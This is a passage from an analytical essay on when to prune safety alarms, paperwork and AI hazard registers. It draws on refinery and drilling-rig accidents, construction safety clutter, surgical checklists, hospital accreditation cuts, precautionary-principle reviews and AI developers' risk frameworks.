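EEMUA's guide puts the deletion of alarms under management of change, the procedure plants use to review a modification before they make it. The guide has separate sections on who may authorise suppression and when operators may shelve an alarm. It also has a class of "highly managed alarms" that need the tightest control. Some alarms are part of a plant's safety case because an earlier hazard analysis relied on an operator to respond to them, so deleting one makes that analysis wrong.

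At the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, operators could shelve an alarm for up to 12 hours, though some alarms had shorter limits and others could not be shelved at all. The refinery's 2023 alarm policy, written after a fatal fire, also allows automatic suppression after a major upset, but only if the hidden alarms are meaningless to the operator at that point and hiding them cannot create a hazard.

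### The fire at Toledo

The fire, on 20 September 2022, killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, who worked at the refinery. Equipment had been failing since the morning. At 5:41 p.m., an operator opened a valve to drain an overfull drum into a nearby tower, then shelved the tower's two high-level alarms as it filled. The tower was full about 14 minutes after the valve opened. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed into a second drum, which supplied gas to the refinery's furnaces.

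Shelving the alarms was understandable, because the operator had opened the valve on purpose and already knew that the level was rising. But the alarms were also a reminder to close the valve, which stayed open until 7:04 p.m., nearly 20 minutes after the fire began. The 12-hour shelving period was long for a vessel that can fill in 14 minutes.

The second drum had its own high-level alarm, which sounded at 6:10 p.m. By about 6:15, the liquid had reached the highest level the drum's gauges could measure, and at 6:17 an operator radioed the workers outside. Between the alarm and the radio call, the control room received 55 alarms. The drum's alarm was colour-coded as high priority, but CSB observes that priorities may not help when an operator is overwhelmed. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff kept answering the most serious alarms quickly as the total rose, but they never faced so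 many in so short a time. The Morrisseys released naphtha from the drum onto the ground, possibly believing that it was mostly water, and the vapour caught fire at 6:46.

As at Milford Haven, the alarms were one cause among several. The refinery had no automatic control to stop the flow into the tower, and it had not fixed the problem after a similar overflow in 2019. The CSB concludes that the alarms contributed by delaying and distracting the operators, who received 3,712 of them in about 12 hours.

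The CSB's counts give a rough idea of how much a better alarm system could have helped. In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times, and the six most frequent accounted for 47.2% of those soundings. One of the six warned of high flow into the second drum from the part of the plant that was overflowing. It pointed to the source of the naphtha, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone acted on it.

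| Alarms in the last 75 minutes | Total | Per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 765 | 102 |
| If the six most frequent had each sounded once | about 410 | 55 |
| If all 203 had each sounded once | 203 | 27 |

Plants can prevent many repeats without deleting or hiding any alarms. With a deadband, for example, an alarm that sounds at 80% does not reset until the level falls below 78%, so a reading that hovers around 80% triggers it only once. The CSB believes such methods would have made the flood manageable enough for the operators to stop the naphtha. That may be right, since fewer repeats would have made the useful warning easier to see. But even the figure in the last row of the table is well above the flood threshold of 10, so the refinery also needed fewer alarms in an emergency, or a shutdown much earlier in the day.

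In February 2022, the same Toledo console averaged 5.65 alarms an hour and was in flood 0.3% of the time, and it met ISA-18.2's targets in most months of that year. On the day of the fire, it averaged 254.5 alarms an hour. The 1% target allows 7.2 hours of flooding in a 30-day month, all of which could happen during one operator's shift. A lower monthly average after a clean-up therefore doesn't show that a plant's operators could cope with an emergency.

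The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, and a vote recorded in the CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025-41* (2025) left that request open. The refinery's current owner has not waited for the standard and now analyses floods daily as well as monthly. It also follows up whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary ORC (BP Husky R4)*.

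### The drilling rig with its alarms off

Gas-well drillers in Oklahoma went further and turned off every alarm. On 22 January 2018, gas blew out of a well in Pittsburg County and caught fire, killing five workers in the driller's cabin. Gas had been entering the well for hours without the crew recognising it. The rig's software let drillers change a set point, silence one alarm, mute all of them or disable the whole alarm system, including the warnings on the screen. Data from the software company show that a driller disabled the system at 6:30 the evening before. Apart from 20 seconds the next morning, it stayed off for the 14 hours until the blowout.

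In a press statement, the CSB gave excessive nuisance alarms as the likely reason, but its full report called the reason unknown and that explanation plausible. The software company also warned that it had never compiled such a record before and had not validated this one.

Leaving the system on might not have saved anyone. CSB reviewed the alarms that would have sounded and found that most were unrelated to the gas. The alarms suited drilling, but the crew were pulling pipe out of the well and circulating fluid. Some limits were also far too loose. Company policy called for a warning when the volume of drilling fluid changed by 5 barrels, or at most 10, but the alarm was set to sound after a loss of 40 or a gain of 15. The drilling contractor, Patterson-UTI, had never rationalised its alarms.

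The CSB's analysis supports the view that the rig needed a different set of alarms for each kind of work. This lesson is narrower than the ones people might draw in the debate over shorter lists, where supporters could cite the case as too many alarms leading to none and opponents could cite it as silenced warnings before a disaster. CSB's *Status Change Summary IADC (Pryor Trust R14)* (2025) reports that the International Association of Drilling Contractors has since led the writing of guidance that includes matching alarms to the type of work. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the CSB also asked the software company to show customers whether the alarms were on or off, which would let managers find out before an accident that a crew had stopped using them.

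### Hazards with no operator and no deadline

The AI hazard register entry "doctors gradually lose diagnostic skill because they rely on AI" would fail an alarm rationalisation. It has a cause and a serious consequence, but it doesn't require a timely response. Almost every slow hazard on the register would fail for the same reason. Excluding slow problems does little harm in a refinery, because the maintenance department handles a pump that needs servicing. A hospital or an AI company may have no equivalent department for slow hazards.

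The team can ask most of the other questions unchanged: what causes the harm, what happens if everyone ignores it, what someone should do and whether another entry already covers it. A bigger difference is that a hazard list has no operator on shift, as a control room always does. The entry's owner has to take the operator's place, and should have agreed to carry out the action.

An entry about lost skill also needs something like a set point, or people will either always treat it as urgent or always ignore it. The hospital could test its doctors twice a year on scans without AI help, and act if their accuracy falls by five percentage points. That threshold would be partly a guess at first, but plants also guess at their set points, then adjust them when an alarm sounds too often or too late.

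Priorities need more care, because plants give more weight to harms that will arrive soon. That makes sense when every response takes minutes, but responses to AI hazards can take anything from a day to several years. A better measure is the time until the harm minus the time needed to prevent it. Suppose the loss of skill would become hard to reverse in five years, and a new training programme would take four and a half years to work. The hospital has six months to start the programme. A software flaw that will matter in one year and takes a week to fix can wait almost twice as long, even though the harm is much closer. Nobody can predict the decline of a skill as precisely as an engineer can calculate how fast a column fills, so the team should record a range and revise it.

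AI companies could borrow the plants' practice of using different alarm lists for different operating states, but not their target alarm rates, which are based on how fast a person can react to a stream of new events. A company could show its staff one set of entries before it trains a model, another before release and a third once customers are using it. It would have to change the set whenever the system changed, for instance when a chatbot gained the ability to make purchases. Otherwise its reviewers, like the Oklahoma drillers, would have warnings meant for a different job.

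Shelving may be the most useful idea to borrow. A product manager who can't deal with an entry this quarter could hide it for three months without approval, and it would automatically reappear afterward. The time limit should depend on how fast the harm could develop; the weakness of the 12-hour limit at Toledo was that it did not. Permanently deleting the entry would need a second person's approval, and that person should first check whether any safety argument or test plan relies on it.

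## How safety paperwork and checklists accumulate

Process plants review their alarms because, under their standards, each alarm should have a reason. Most other safety work never gets such a review. After an accident or an audit, organisations add forms, briefings and signatures, and they seldom remove the old ones. Researchers can explain well why this paperwork grows, but they know much less about what happens when someone cuts it. The largest recent cut, in the rules for American hospitals, removed far fewer demands than you would think from the numbers.

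### Safety clutter

In 2018, the safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work any safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, summarise the three ways in which Rae's group thought it builds up:

- Duplication: two or more activities do the same job.
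- Generalisation: an organisation applies a rule outside the setting that needs it, as when office staff have to follow the same protocols as field workers in dangerous jobs.
- Over-specification: a simple practice acquires so much detail that it becomes a burden.

An AI hazard register can grow in all three ways. A company might add a new row about leaked customer data after every audit, copy "agent makes unauthorised purchases" into the registers of products that can't buy anything, or split "chatbot gives a wrong dose" into fifteen rows, one for each kind of drug.

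Rae and colleagues describe three harms of useless activity. It takes time from useful activity. It makes people cynical, so they complete forms just to have completed them, which the researchers call "surface compliance". It also interferes with the job itself and with better ways to do it. Surface compliance is probably the most serious of these for a hazard register, because people who have learned to tick boxes without thinking will do the same for the important hazards.

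Clutter persists because adding safety work is easier than removing it. Accidents and outside pressure regularly prompt people to add more, but few events prompt anyone to remove any. Removal also requires more evidence. A manager can introduce a form after an accident without showing that it would have prevented the accident, but dropping the form later requires showing that it does nothing. Raheemy and colleagues point out that nobody has rigorously evaluated most safety practices, so a manager who wants to drop one usually has no evidence to offer.

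The length of a list in the long run depends on how fast entries are added and removed. Suppose a team adds 24 entries to a register every year and removes 10% of the existing ones. The register will settle at 240 entries, since at that length the team removes as many as it adds. If the team cuts the register to 60 entries and then returns to the same rates, it will have about 134 entries after five years. To stay at 60, the team would have to remove 40% of the entries each year or add only six.

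### What people in construction call clutter

In two recent studies, researchers asked people in construction what clutter looks like. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in Australia from contractors, clients, regulators, unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long focus groups with 29 safety professionals. One of the team also spent about 200 hours on 11 sites, following crews through whole shifts.

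Australian builders have to write a "safe work method statement" for high-risk jobs, setting out the hazards and how to control them. A union representative in Lim's study had seen one that ran to 32 pages, and doubted that anyone could remember more than the first few. An employers' representative said some firms knew that nobody read statements of 60 to 90 pages, so they gave workers an extra card to fill in that covered the same hazards. A consultant said the statements grow because people add something after every incident or near miss, and nobody takes anything out.

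Raheemy and colleagues heard similar stories. One crew listened to the same advice about heat in three meetings in one day, all for one task. Another participant spent more than an hour and a half every morning on four forms. The researchers sorted such complaints into 11 types in four families. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for an AI hazard register.

| Family | Types | Example from construction | In a hazard register |
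|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | A permit needs four signatures, though only one signatory has relevant oversight | Five teams rate an entry that only one of them understands |
| Irrelevant | Misguided, misplaced, dead-end | A welder attends training meant for other trades | Entries go to a team that can't change the product |
| Inaccessible | Unreachable, noisy, buried | Lessons from past work sit in quarterly PDFs that are hard to search | One grave hazard sits among 200 minor ones |
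| Invalid | Incorrect, obsolete | New staff receive training for work the site no longer does | An entry describes a model that the company has retired |

Raheemy and colleagues think an organisation can repair the first three kinds by redesigning the activity, and should remove only the invalid kind. They apply the labels to features of an activity, such as one signature or one field on a form, instead of to the whole activity. This is useful for hazard lists because an entry that nobody acts on may have the wrong owner. An editor who checks the owner before deleting the entry may be able to fix the problem and keep the hazard on the list.

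The interviews are good evidence of how burdensome the paperwork is. Workers know how long a form takes, and they can admit that they tick boxes without checking anything. They are much less able to judge whether a form prevents accidents. A worker who has inspected a harness a thousand times and found nothing wrong may conclude that the inspection is pointless, even if the next one would have caught a frayed strap. Neither study measured injuries. Raheemy and colleagues don't claim that removing clutter would reduce deaths, and Lim and colleagues say the consequences of removing suspected clutter are untested.

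Both teams also asked specifically about clutter, so their examples can't show how much of a typical safety system is useless. Large builders such as Multiplex and Laing O'Rourke helped fund Lim's study and would save money with less paperwork. But the union representatives, who have less reason to want weaker rules, made many of the same complaints.

Health workers have made similar complaints. AHRQ PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023) summarises a survey of staff in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork, duplication and "intentional rounding", in which nurses check on patients at set times, as low-value practices. A nurse may feel that a visit that finds nothing wrong wastes time, but the patient might disagree, and a survey of staff alone can't show which of them is right.

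### Why firms hesitate to remove it

Safety paperwork accumulates partly because companies fear blame. A regulator told Lim and colleagues that companies may keep old procedures because they fear being held to account if they change one and an accident follows. Other participants described documents written mainly for lawyers. In Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?*, a summary of the same research, participants say that this defensive paperwork gives little protection. It can even create a legal problem. One contractor pointed out that if a company's rules require a written record and a worker does the check without recording it, the company has broken its own rules.

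Outsiders also make it hard for a firm to cut paperwork on its own. One contractor had nine audits in 20 days. Another dealt with four or five external auditors a year, who disagreed about what its system should contain, so it constantly rewrote documents to satisfy them. A firm that deletes a form may have to bring it back for the next client.

Some interviewees suspected that safety departments produce documents to justify their own existence. That may be true in places, but companies also have a good reason to hesitate before cutting paperwork. Lingard warns that a company that misjudges what is clutter could remove something that protects workers.

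### The surgical checklist

Surgery, unlike construction, has data on deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operating theatres, with questions such as whether the team has the right patient and operation. Haynes and others tested it in eight hospitals around the world and published the results in 2009. Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%, according to *Surgical checklists*, a later study of how staff use the list.

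In 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly whether they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and others compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with the three months after, and found almost no change in complications. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes that deaths in that study fell by 8.5%, which was not statistically significant.

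| | Pilot (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after the checklist | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The results for deaths conflict less than they seem to. The pilot's percentages represent about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it. With numbers that small, the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 17% to 65%. Ontario's 95% interval runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. A true reduction of just under 20% would fit both studies, though only at the edge of each range. The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect a 47% reduction, which would have lowered the death rate there to about 0.38%.

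Implementation probably explains part of the gap. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* describes Ontario's adoption as rapid, with little organised effort to help hospitals use the list. It contrasts this with South Carolina, where a statewide programme reduced deaths by 22%. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, say the South Carolina programme had twelve parts, and that each hospital formed a team of clinicians and executives to lead it. They designed it this way because they believed the checklist works only if surgical teams change how they behave. Ontario's hospitals reported using their checklists in nearly every operation, so a high rate of completed checklists doesn't guarantee a large benefit.

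However, South Carolina's hospitals volunteered for their twelve-part programme, so they may have been the ones that were going to improve anyway. Ontario's results include hospitals that adopted a checklist only because the province wanted them to.

The benefit of a checklist also depends on the starting level of risk. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports almost 30% lower odds of death after a Chilean teaching hospital adopted the list, and suggests that checklists help most where care has room to improve. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality*, which covers emergency abdominal surgery in many countries, found the largest absolute benefits in poorer countries, where death rates were higher to begin with. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the pilot's rate after it, but this explains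 a small absolute gain better than a small percentage gain.

Study design is another problem, because the pilot and the Ontario study were before-and-after comparisons, like many of the alarm studies. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% fall in deaths. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is unlikely to be the cause. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of the programme may have contributed to the fall.

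Checklist length is the least likely explanation for the difference in results. Hospitals adapted the list to their own needs, but the good results and the disappointing one all came from versions of the same short checklist. None of these studies compared a short version with a long one, so they offer little support for the idea that cutting a checklist from 40 items to 19 would save lives. They do suggest that an AI company with a short release checklist still has to make sure its engineers stop and discuss the answers.

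### The hospital requirements that disappeared

The Joint Commission is a non-profit that inspects and accredits more than 23,000 American hospitals and other healthcare providers. Its rules include federal conditions that hospitals must meet to be paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and many requirements that the Commission has added. In 2022 it started to review the requirements it had added.

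According to *Reducing the Burden* (Petrovic, 2023), a requirement came up for review if no federal or state regulation depended on it, it had been in force for at least three years, and inspectors had cited it five times or fewer in full inspections from 2017 to 2019. Reviewers then asked whether citations were rare because hospitals had all adopted the practice, because the requirement repeated another one, or because inspectors found it hard to judge consistently. *The Joint Commission Eliminates 14% of Its Standards*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, adds that the review considered whether compliance cost more than the estimated benefit to patients. The first round removed 168 requirements, 56 of them for hospitals.

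In the second round, 1,144 requirements met the three conditions across seven programmes for laboratories, nursing homes and other providers outside the main hospital programme (Joint Commission, 2023). The organisation deleted or merged 203 of them, or 18%. The share ranged from 9% for office-based surgery to 28% for laboratories. The organisation therefore used the citation record to choose which requirements to examine, and it kept more than four in five of the rarely cited ones.

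That caution makes sense, because inspectors may rarely cite a requirement simply because everyone obeys it. But according to Petrovic, broad compliance was one of the things reviewers looked for when deciding what to drop, and a practice that everyone follows while inspectors check it could become less common once they stop. Similarly, if "model reveals patients' names" never causes an incident because engineers test for it before each release, deleting it from a hazard list could end the testing.

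The biggest cut came later. Joint Commission (2025) announced that it was removing 714 requirements from the hospital programme, on top of about 400 that it had announced across its programmes in 2023. Katten, another law firm, reports that the organisation evaluated every standard for redundancy, practicality, relevance and obsolescence. The total fell by half, from 1,551 to 774, when the new manual took effect in January 2026. (That is a drop of 777, slightly more than the announced figure.)

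Much of the reduction came from rearranging the rules. The American Hospital Association told hospital cleaning and environmental managers that the requirements in their area had been "consolidated, not eliminated". In Health Facilities Management's *Joint Commission shares more details about Accreditation 360*, a Joint Commission executive says that three long requirements about inspecting, testing and maintaining medical equipment became a single sentence, "with the same expectations". A specialist at a hospital engineering society says in the same article that everything that used to count as a deficiency still does.

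Joint Commission's *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025) shows what became of each old requirement, over 262 pages. Here is what happened to the first 41:

| Outcome | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Moved to a new place in the manual | 19 |
| Moved and reworded | 1 |
| Merged with others | 6 |
| Deleted, but replaced by a more direct requirement or moved to guidance | 14 |
| Simply deleted | 1 |

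The first 41 are not a random sample, and other chapters may look different, but they show how misleading a count can be. Only one was deleted outright, a requirement that hospitals enforce their smoking policy. Seven requirements about hazardous materials became one that is several times as long as most of the originals. The 14 in the fourth row are harder to trace because the document doesn't specify which new requirement or guidance replaced each one.

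The announcements contain no data on how any of these cuts affected patients. Even a careful study of the 2026 change might find little effect, because hospitals still have to do most of the same things. Joint Commission staff told Arnett, the editor of a magazine for medical-equipment managers, that the inspection process "should feel the exact same". The shorter manual may save readers time, but it isn't evidence that a hospital can safely stop doing half of what it did.

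Merging requirements may also cause problems. Morrissey (2025), in *Joint Commission's Accreditation 360*, gives the example of a merger between two standards for utilities such as power and ventilation, one for critical areas like operating theatres and the other for ordinary patient rooms. Morrissey reports that hospital staff worry such mergers will make hospitals more likely to receive the more serious kind of finding, which brings a follow-up inspection within 45 days. It was too early to know whether they were right. A similar problem could arise in a hazard register if an editor merged "chatbot gives wrong medical advice" with "chatbot gives wrong opening hours" under "inaccurate output". The new entry would need a single severity rating, which would be wrong for one of the two hazards.

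### AI risk forms

AI developers already have long official lists to work from. In July 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 600-1, a profile of the risks of generative AI. It lists 12 risks, from confidently stated falsehoods to help with making chemical or biological weapons, and just over 200 suggested actions to manage them. A draft published that April had 13 risks and more than 400 actions. A team that spent ten minutes deciding whether each action in the final version applied would need more than 33 hours.

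The profile is voluntary, and many of its actions suit some organisations better than others. A small firm that buys a chatbot, for example, has no control over how the developer trained it. As a catalogue, the profile can be long without doing much harm. It would become clutter if clients or auditors demanded that every supplier respond to every action, which is how some of the Australian builders ended up with documents that nobody reads.

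There is less evidence about what AI teams do with such forms. In a 2020 study, Madaio, Stark, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who work on AI products. They found that a checklist could turn a company's informal efforts into a regular process and support employees who raise concerns alone. They also warned that teams may misuse a checklist that doesn't fit their needs. They examined what practitioners wanted from a checklist and what worried them about it, but did not test whether adopting one made products fairer.

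The most direct evidence of how developers use risk templates comes from the public model cards described earlier, where they had left the template blank in 83% of the cards with a risk section. That looks like surface compliance, although many of the cards belong to hobbyists, who have no reviewer to satisfy and few users to protect. A company's staff might fill in every box and still change nothing. The company could check by counting how many of its last 50 completed risk forms led someone to run a test, alter a feature or delay a release. If only two or three did, it should find out who reads the forms before adding another question.

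## Weighing a missed hazard against a spurious one

A single missed hazard can do far more harm than two weeks wasted on a spurious one, which is the best reason to keep doubtful entries. But a team has limited time. An editor can compare the two errors for each entry using rough estimates of likelihood, loss and effort. This works well for ordinary hazards but badly for claimed catastrophes.

### A rule for keeping an entry

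Suppose a hazard has a probability p of being real, and would cause a loss L if it is real and the company ignores it. Ignoring it then has an expected cost of p × L. If the company works on the hazard, it pays a cost c and averts a share r of the loss, so its expected cost is p × L × (1 − r) + c. Working on the hazard is the cheaper choice when:

p × L × r > c

The cost c includes attention taken from other entries. If an engineer is paid $10,000 for two weeks of work and would otherwise have prevented $10,000 of harm elsewhere, c is $20,000. The table applies the rule to three invented entries at that cost.

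| Entry | p | L | r | p × L × r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot gives wrong doses | 0.02 | $50 million | 0.1 | $100,000 | Keep |
| Shop's chatbot quotes old prices | 0.3 | $200,000 | 0.1 | $6,000 | Drop |
| Model helps someone attack a power grid | 1 in 5,000 | $10 billion | 0.01 | $20,000 | Breaks even; keep if p is any higher |

The company drops the old prices from its list, even though they are 15 times as likely as the wrong doses. Even if the old prices were certain to occur, the work would prevent only $20,000 of losses, exactly what it costs. The entry fails because r, the share of the loss that the work prevents, is low. If a software fix could prevent 80% of the loss for the same money, the entry would be worth $48,000 and the company should keep it. Before dropping an entry, an editor should therefore ask whether anyone knows a better remedy.

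For the wrong doses, the break-even probability is 1 in 250. The company could investigate 250 hazards with similar stakes, find that only one was real, and still break even. So a register in which only a quarter of the entries are sound could be well worth its cost. People who want shorter lists have to show that the stakes are lower than this, or that the surplus entries take up more than $20,000 worth of attention.

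### Why claimed catastrophes always pass

The power-grid entry is worth keeping if the probability of the event is above 1 in 5,000, but nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. One expert might say 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, with no data to decide between them. The entry is worth $100,000 at the first estimate and $1,000 at the second. An advocate who can't defend a higher probability can instead claim a larger loss. If the loss is $1 trillion, the entry is worth keeping at any probability above 1 in 500,000.

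Suppose a company has 300 entries like this one and believes that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real. Keeping each entry averts an expected $50,000 of losses, so the company keeps them all and spends $6 million to avert an expected $15 million. If the true chance is 1 in 20,000, the same $6 million averts only an expected $1.5 million. The company is unlikely to learn of the mistake from experience, because it will probably see nothing happen either way. If the hazards are independent, the chance that none of the 300 is real is 86% in the first case and 99% in the second.

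The estimate of r can be just as unreliable. A product team may not know what to do about "AI causes the collapse of civilisation". If two weeks of work would avert a millionth of a $10 billion loss, rather than a hundredth, the entry is worth at most $10,000 and fails even if the hazard is certain. A team can remove some catastrophic entries by asking what the work would consist of and how much it would prevent, without arguing about how likely the hazards are.

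A capacity limit removes more entries. Suppose the team has time for 25 entries of similar size a year, and the least valuable of them is worth $60,000. Adding another entry means dropping that one, which costs $60,000. The 300 catastrophe entries, worth $50,000 each, therefore have to wait, and the wrong doses stay on the list. But a limit on numbers can't correct inflated estimates. If advocates of those 300 entries had claimed losses of $100 billion, each entry would be worth $500,000, and they would take all 25 places, including the one held by the wrong doses.

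An evidence standard deals with that problem by requiring some grounds for p before L counts. European law has tried to set one for the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious threat before the science is certain. The European Commission's guidance asks for a preliminary scientific evaluation that shows "reasonable grounds" for concern. Garnett and Parsons (2017) examined 15 EU laws and legal decisions in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* and found that lawmakers had followed this guidance inconsistently. Courts had been more consistent in requiring plausible evidence of a hazard. Other scholars they discuss call the minimum an "epistemic threshold", below which it makes no sense to claim a risk, but there is no agreement on where it lies.

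A company can set the standard for entries on its own list. It could require each entry to describe every step from the AI system to the harm, with some evidence that each step is possible, such as an experiment or an incident in a similar system. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk include a causal path of this kind. The Commission's guidance also allows for making someone responsible for producing missing evidence. For a doubtful catastrophe, a company might have someone spend two days reading before it commits an engineer for two weeks.

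A higher standard for listing hazards will exclude more real ones in their early stages. How much that matters depends on how often hazards that seem unfounded turn out to be real.

### The European review of alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), published in a European Environment Agency report, is the best-known search for cases in which governments regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples from books, articles, websites and interviews, then compared each with scientific reviews, giving priority to those by international panels. Only four met their definition of a false positive.

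| Category | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Damage to the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | 13% | MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

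Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced" and should not stop governments from taking precautions. The first row is the most worrying for anyone who plans to shorten a hazard list. Almost a third of the hazards that writers had cited as examples of overreaction were real dangers, including acid rain, asbestos in schools, second-hand smoke and global warming. If AI experts who dismiss hazards are wrong that often, deleting whatever they dismiss would be reckless.

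The review also gives a reason to distrust some people who ask for deletions. It describes companies that recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on the suspected dangers of their products, whether or not those dangers were real. An AI company that shortens the hazard list for its own product has a similar conflict of interest, even if everyone involved is sincere.

The count of four false positives in 88 cases is much less solid than the count of 28 real risks, because it depends on a strict definition. A case counted as a false positive only if a government had regulated the activity and there was "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the suspected risk did not exist.

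The first condition excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, but health agencies never restricted the vaccine, so the review counts the claim as an unregulated alarm. The scare still did harm by lowering vaccination rates in Britain. Excluding it makes sense in a study of regulation, but an entry on a hazard list is itself an alarm and can waste attention even if no government acts on it. Some of the 11 unregulated alarms should therefore count as false positives when judging a hazard list, though not all of them, since they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users.

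The second condition is hard to meet, because showing that something is harmless takes far more evidence than raising a doubt. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Hansen and Tickner's undecided group includes claims as different as "mad cow" disease in people and a link between nightlights and leukaemia. Some of these may since have proved to be real risks, and others false positives.

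The "too narrow" category causes a different problem. It covers cases where the alleged danger may not exist but the same activity poses another one. The review places the link between second-hand smoke and breast cancer here, and lists lung cancer separately as a real risk. A regulator can restrict smoking without separating the two, but the editor of a hazard list has to separate them because each entry is a claim about a particular harm. A sound entry about lung cancer would not justify keeping an unfounded one about breast cancer.

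If every undecided, unregulated and "too narrow" case were a false alarm, the total would be 54 of 88, or 61%, so the true share of false alarms, as a hazard list's editor would count them, lies between 5% and 61%. Later descriptions tend to leave out this uncertainty. Garnett and Parsons report that all but four cases were real or undecided, although 24 of the others were neither.

The selection of cases matters as much as the definitions. Most of the 88 came from a few sources whose writers were arguing that society overreacts to danger. Such writers choose famous disputes, not a pointless labelling rule for a minor solvent, so we can't tell from the review what share of all precautionary rules are unnecessary. The review may also have missed well-known candidates. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the editors of the agency's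 first report on early warnings found no false positive strong enough to include, but suggested examining the Y2K computer bug and the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea, neither of which is among the 88.

Hansen and Tickner also write that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, meaning real dangers that governments ignored. But the agency chose the case studies in its first report to illustrate early warnings that nobody had acted on, so a count of them can't be compared with a count of rejected complaints.

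A regulation also passes through much more scrutiny than an entry on a hazard list. Hansen and Tickner attribute the shortage of false positives partly to the hurdles that agencies face, including court review, cost-benefit analysis and pressure from industry. Most spurious hazards never become regulations, but anyone at a workshop can add "spam filter resists being switched off" to a hazard list in seconds. Their review is good evidence that a confident dismissal is not enough to justify deleting a serious hazard, but it gives little reason to think that most entries on an unscreened list are real.

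### What a false alarm can cost

The 1976 swine flu scare, one of the four false positives, is useful for testing the keep-or-drop rule because historians have recorded what officials knew and spent. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population at a planned cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December, and the pandemic never came.

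The decision to vaccinate looks better than its result. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar economic loss, the programme was worth its planned cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7%. Lawsuits and other spending brought the final cost to roughly $224 million, which raises the break-even figure to about 11%. Many experts at the time thought a pandemic was more likely than that, because every new strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given the science of the day.

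The harm went beyond the money spent. By mid-December, health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. Many of the scientists who advised Ford had thought there was little to lose, so they set c too low. An AI company can make the same mistake with a safeguard. If a chatbot refuses all medical questions to avoid giving a wrong dose, it will also refuse someone who needs to know whether to call an ambulance.

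Besides vaccinating everyone or doing nothing, the officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, as one adviser suggested. That would have avoided the injuries in 1976, but the head of the federal disease agency reportedly thought distribution would take too long. In 1957, staff had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began. Waiting for evidence is sensible only if the remedy will still work when the evidence arrives, so r has to be estimated for a late start as well as an early one.

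### A cyber threat that was only early

AI hazards in biology and cybersecurity are a clear case in which waiting was reasonable but deletion would have been a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reported that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in either area. It defined severe as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An editor who kept only hazards that were credible for existing systems could have cited that sentence as grounds for deleting both.

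OpenAI kept both categories because it expected its models to reach that level soon. It had also defined two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model rates High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. It rates Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

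| Date | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Models not yet capable of severe biological or cyber harm |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent treated as High in biology |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on a set of hacking challenges |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% |
| 7 August 2026 | Critical cyber capability can't be ruled out for Astra, an upcoming model |
| 18 August 2026 | Preliminary evidence that Astra may meet the Critical threshold |

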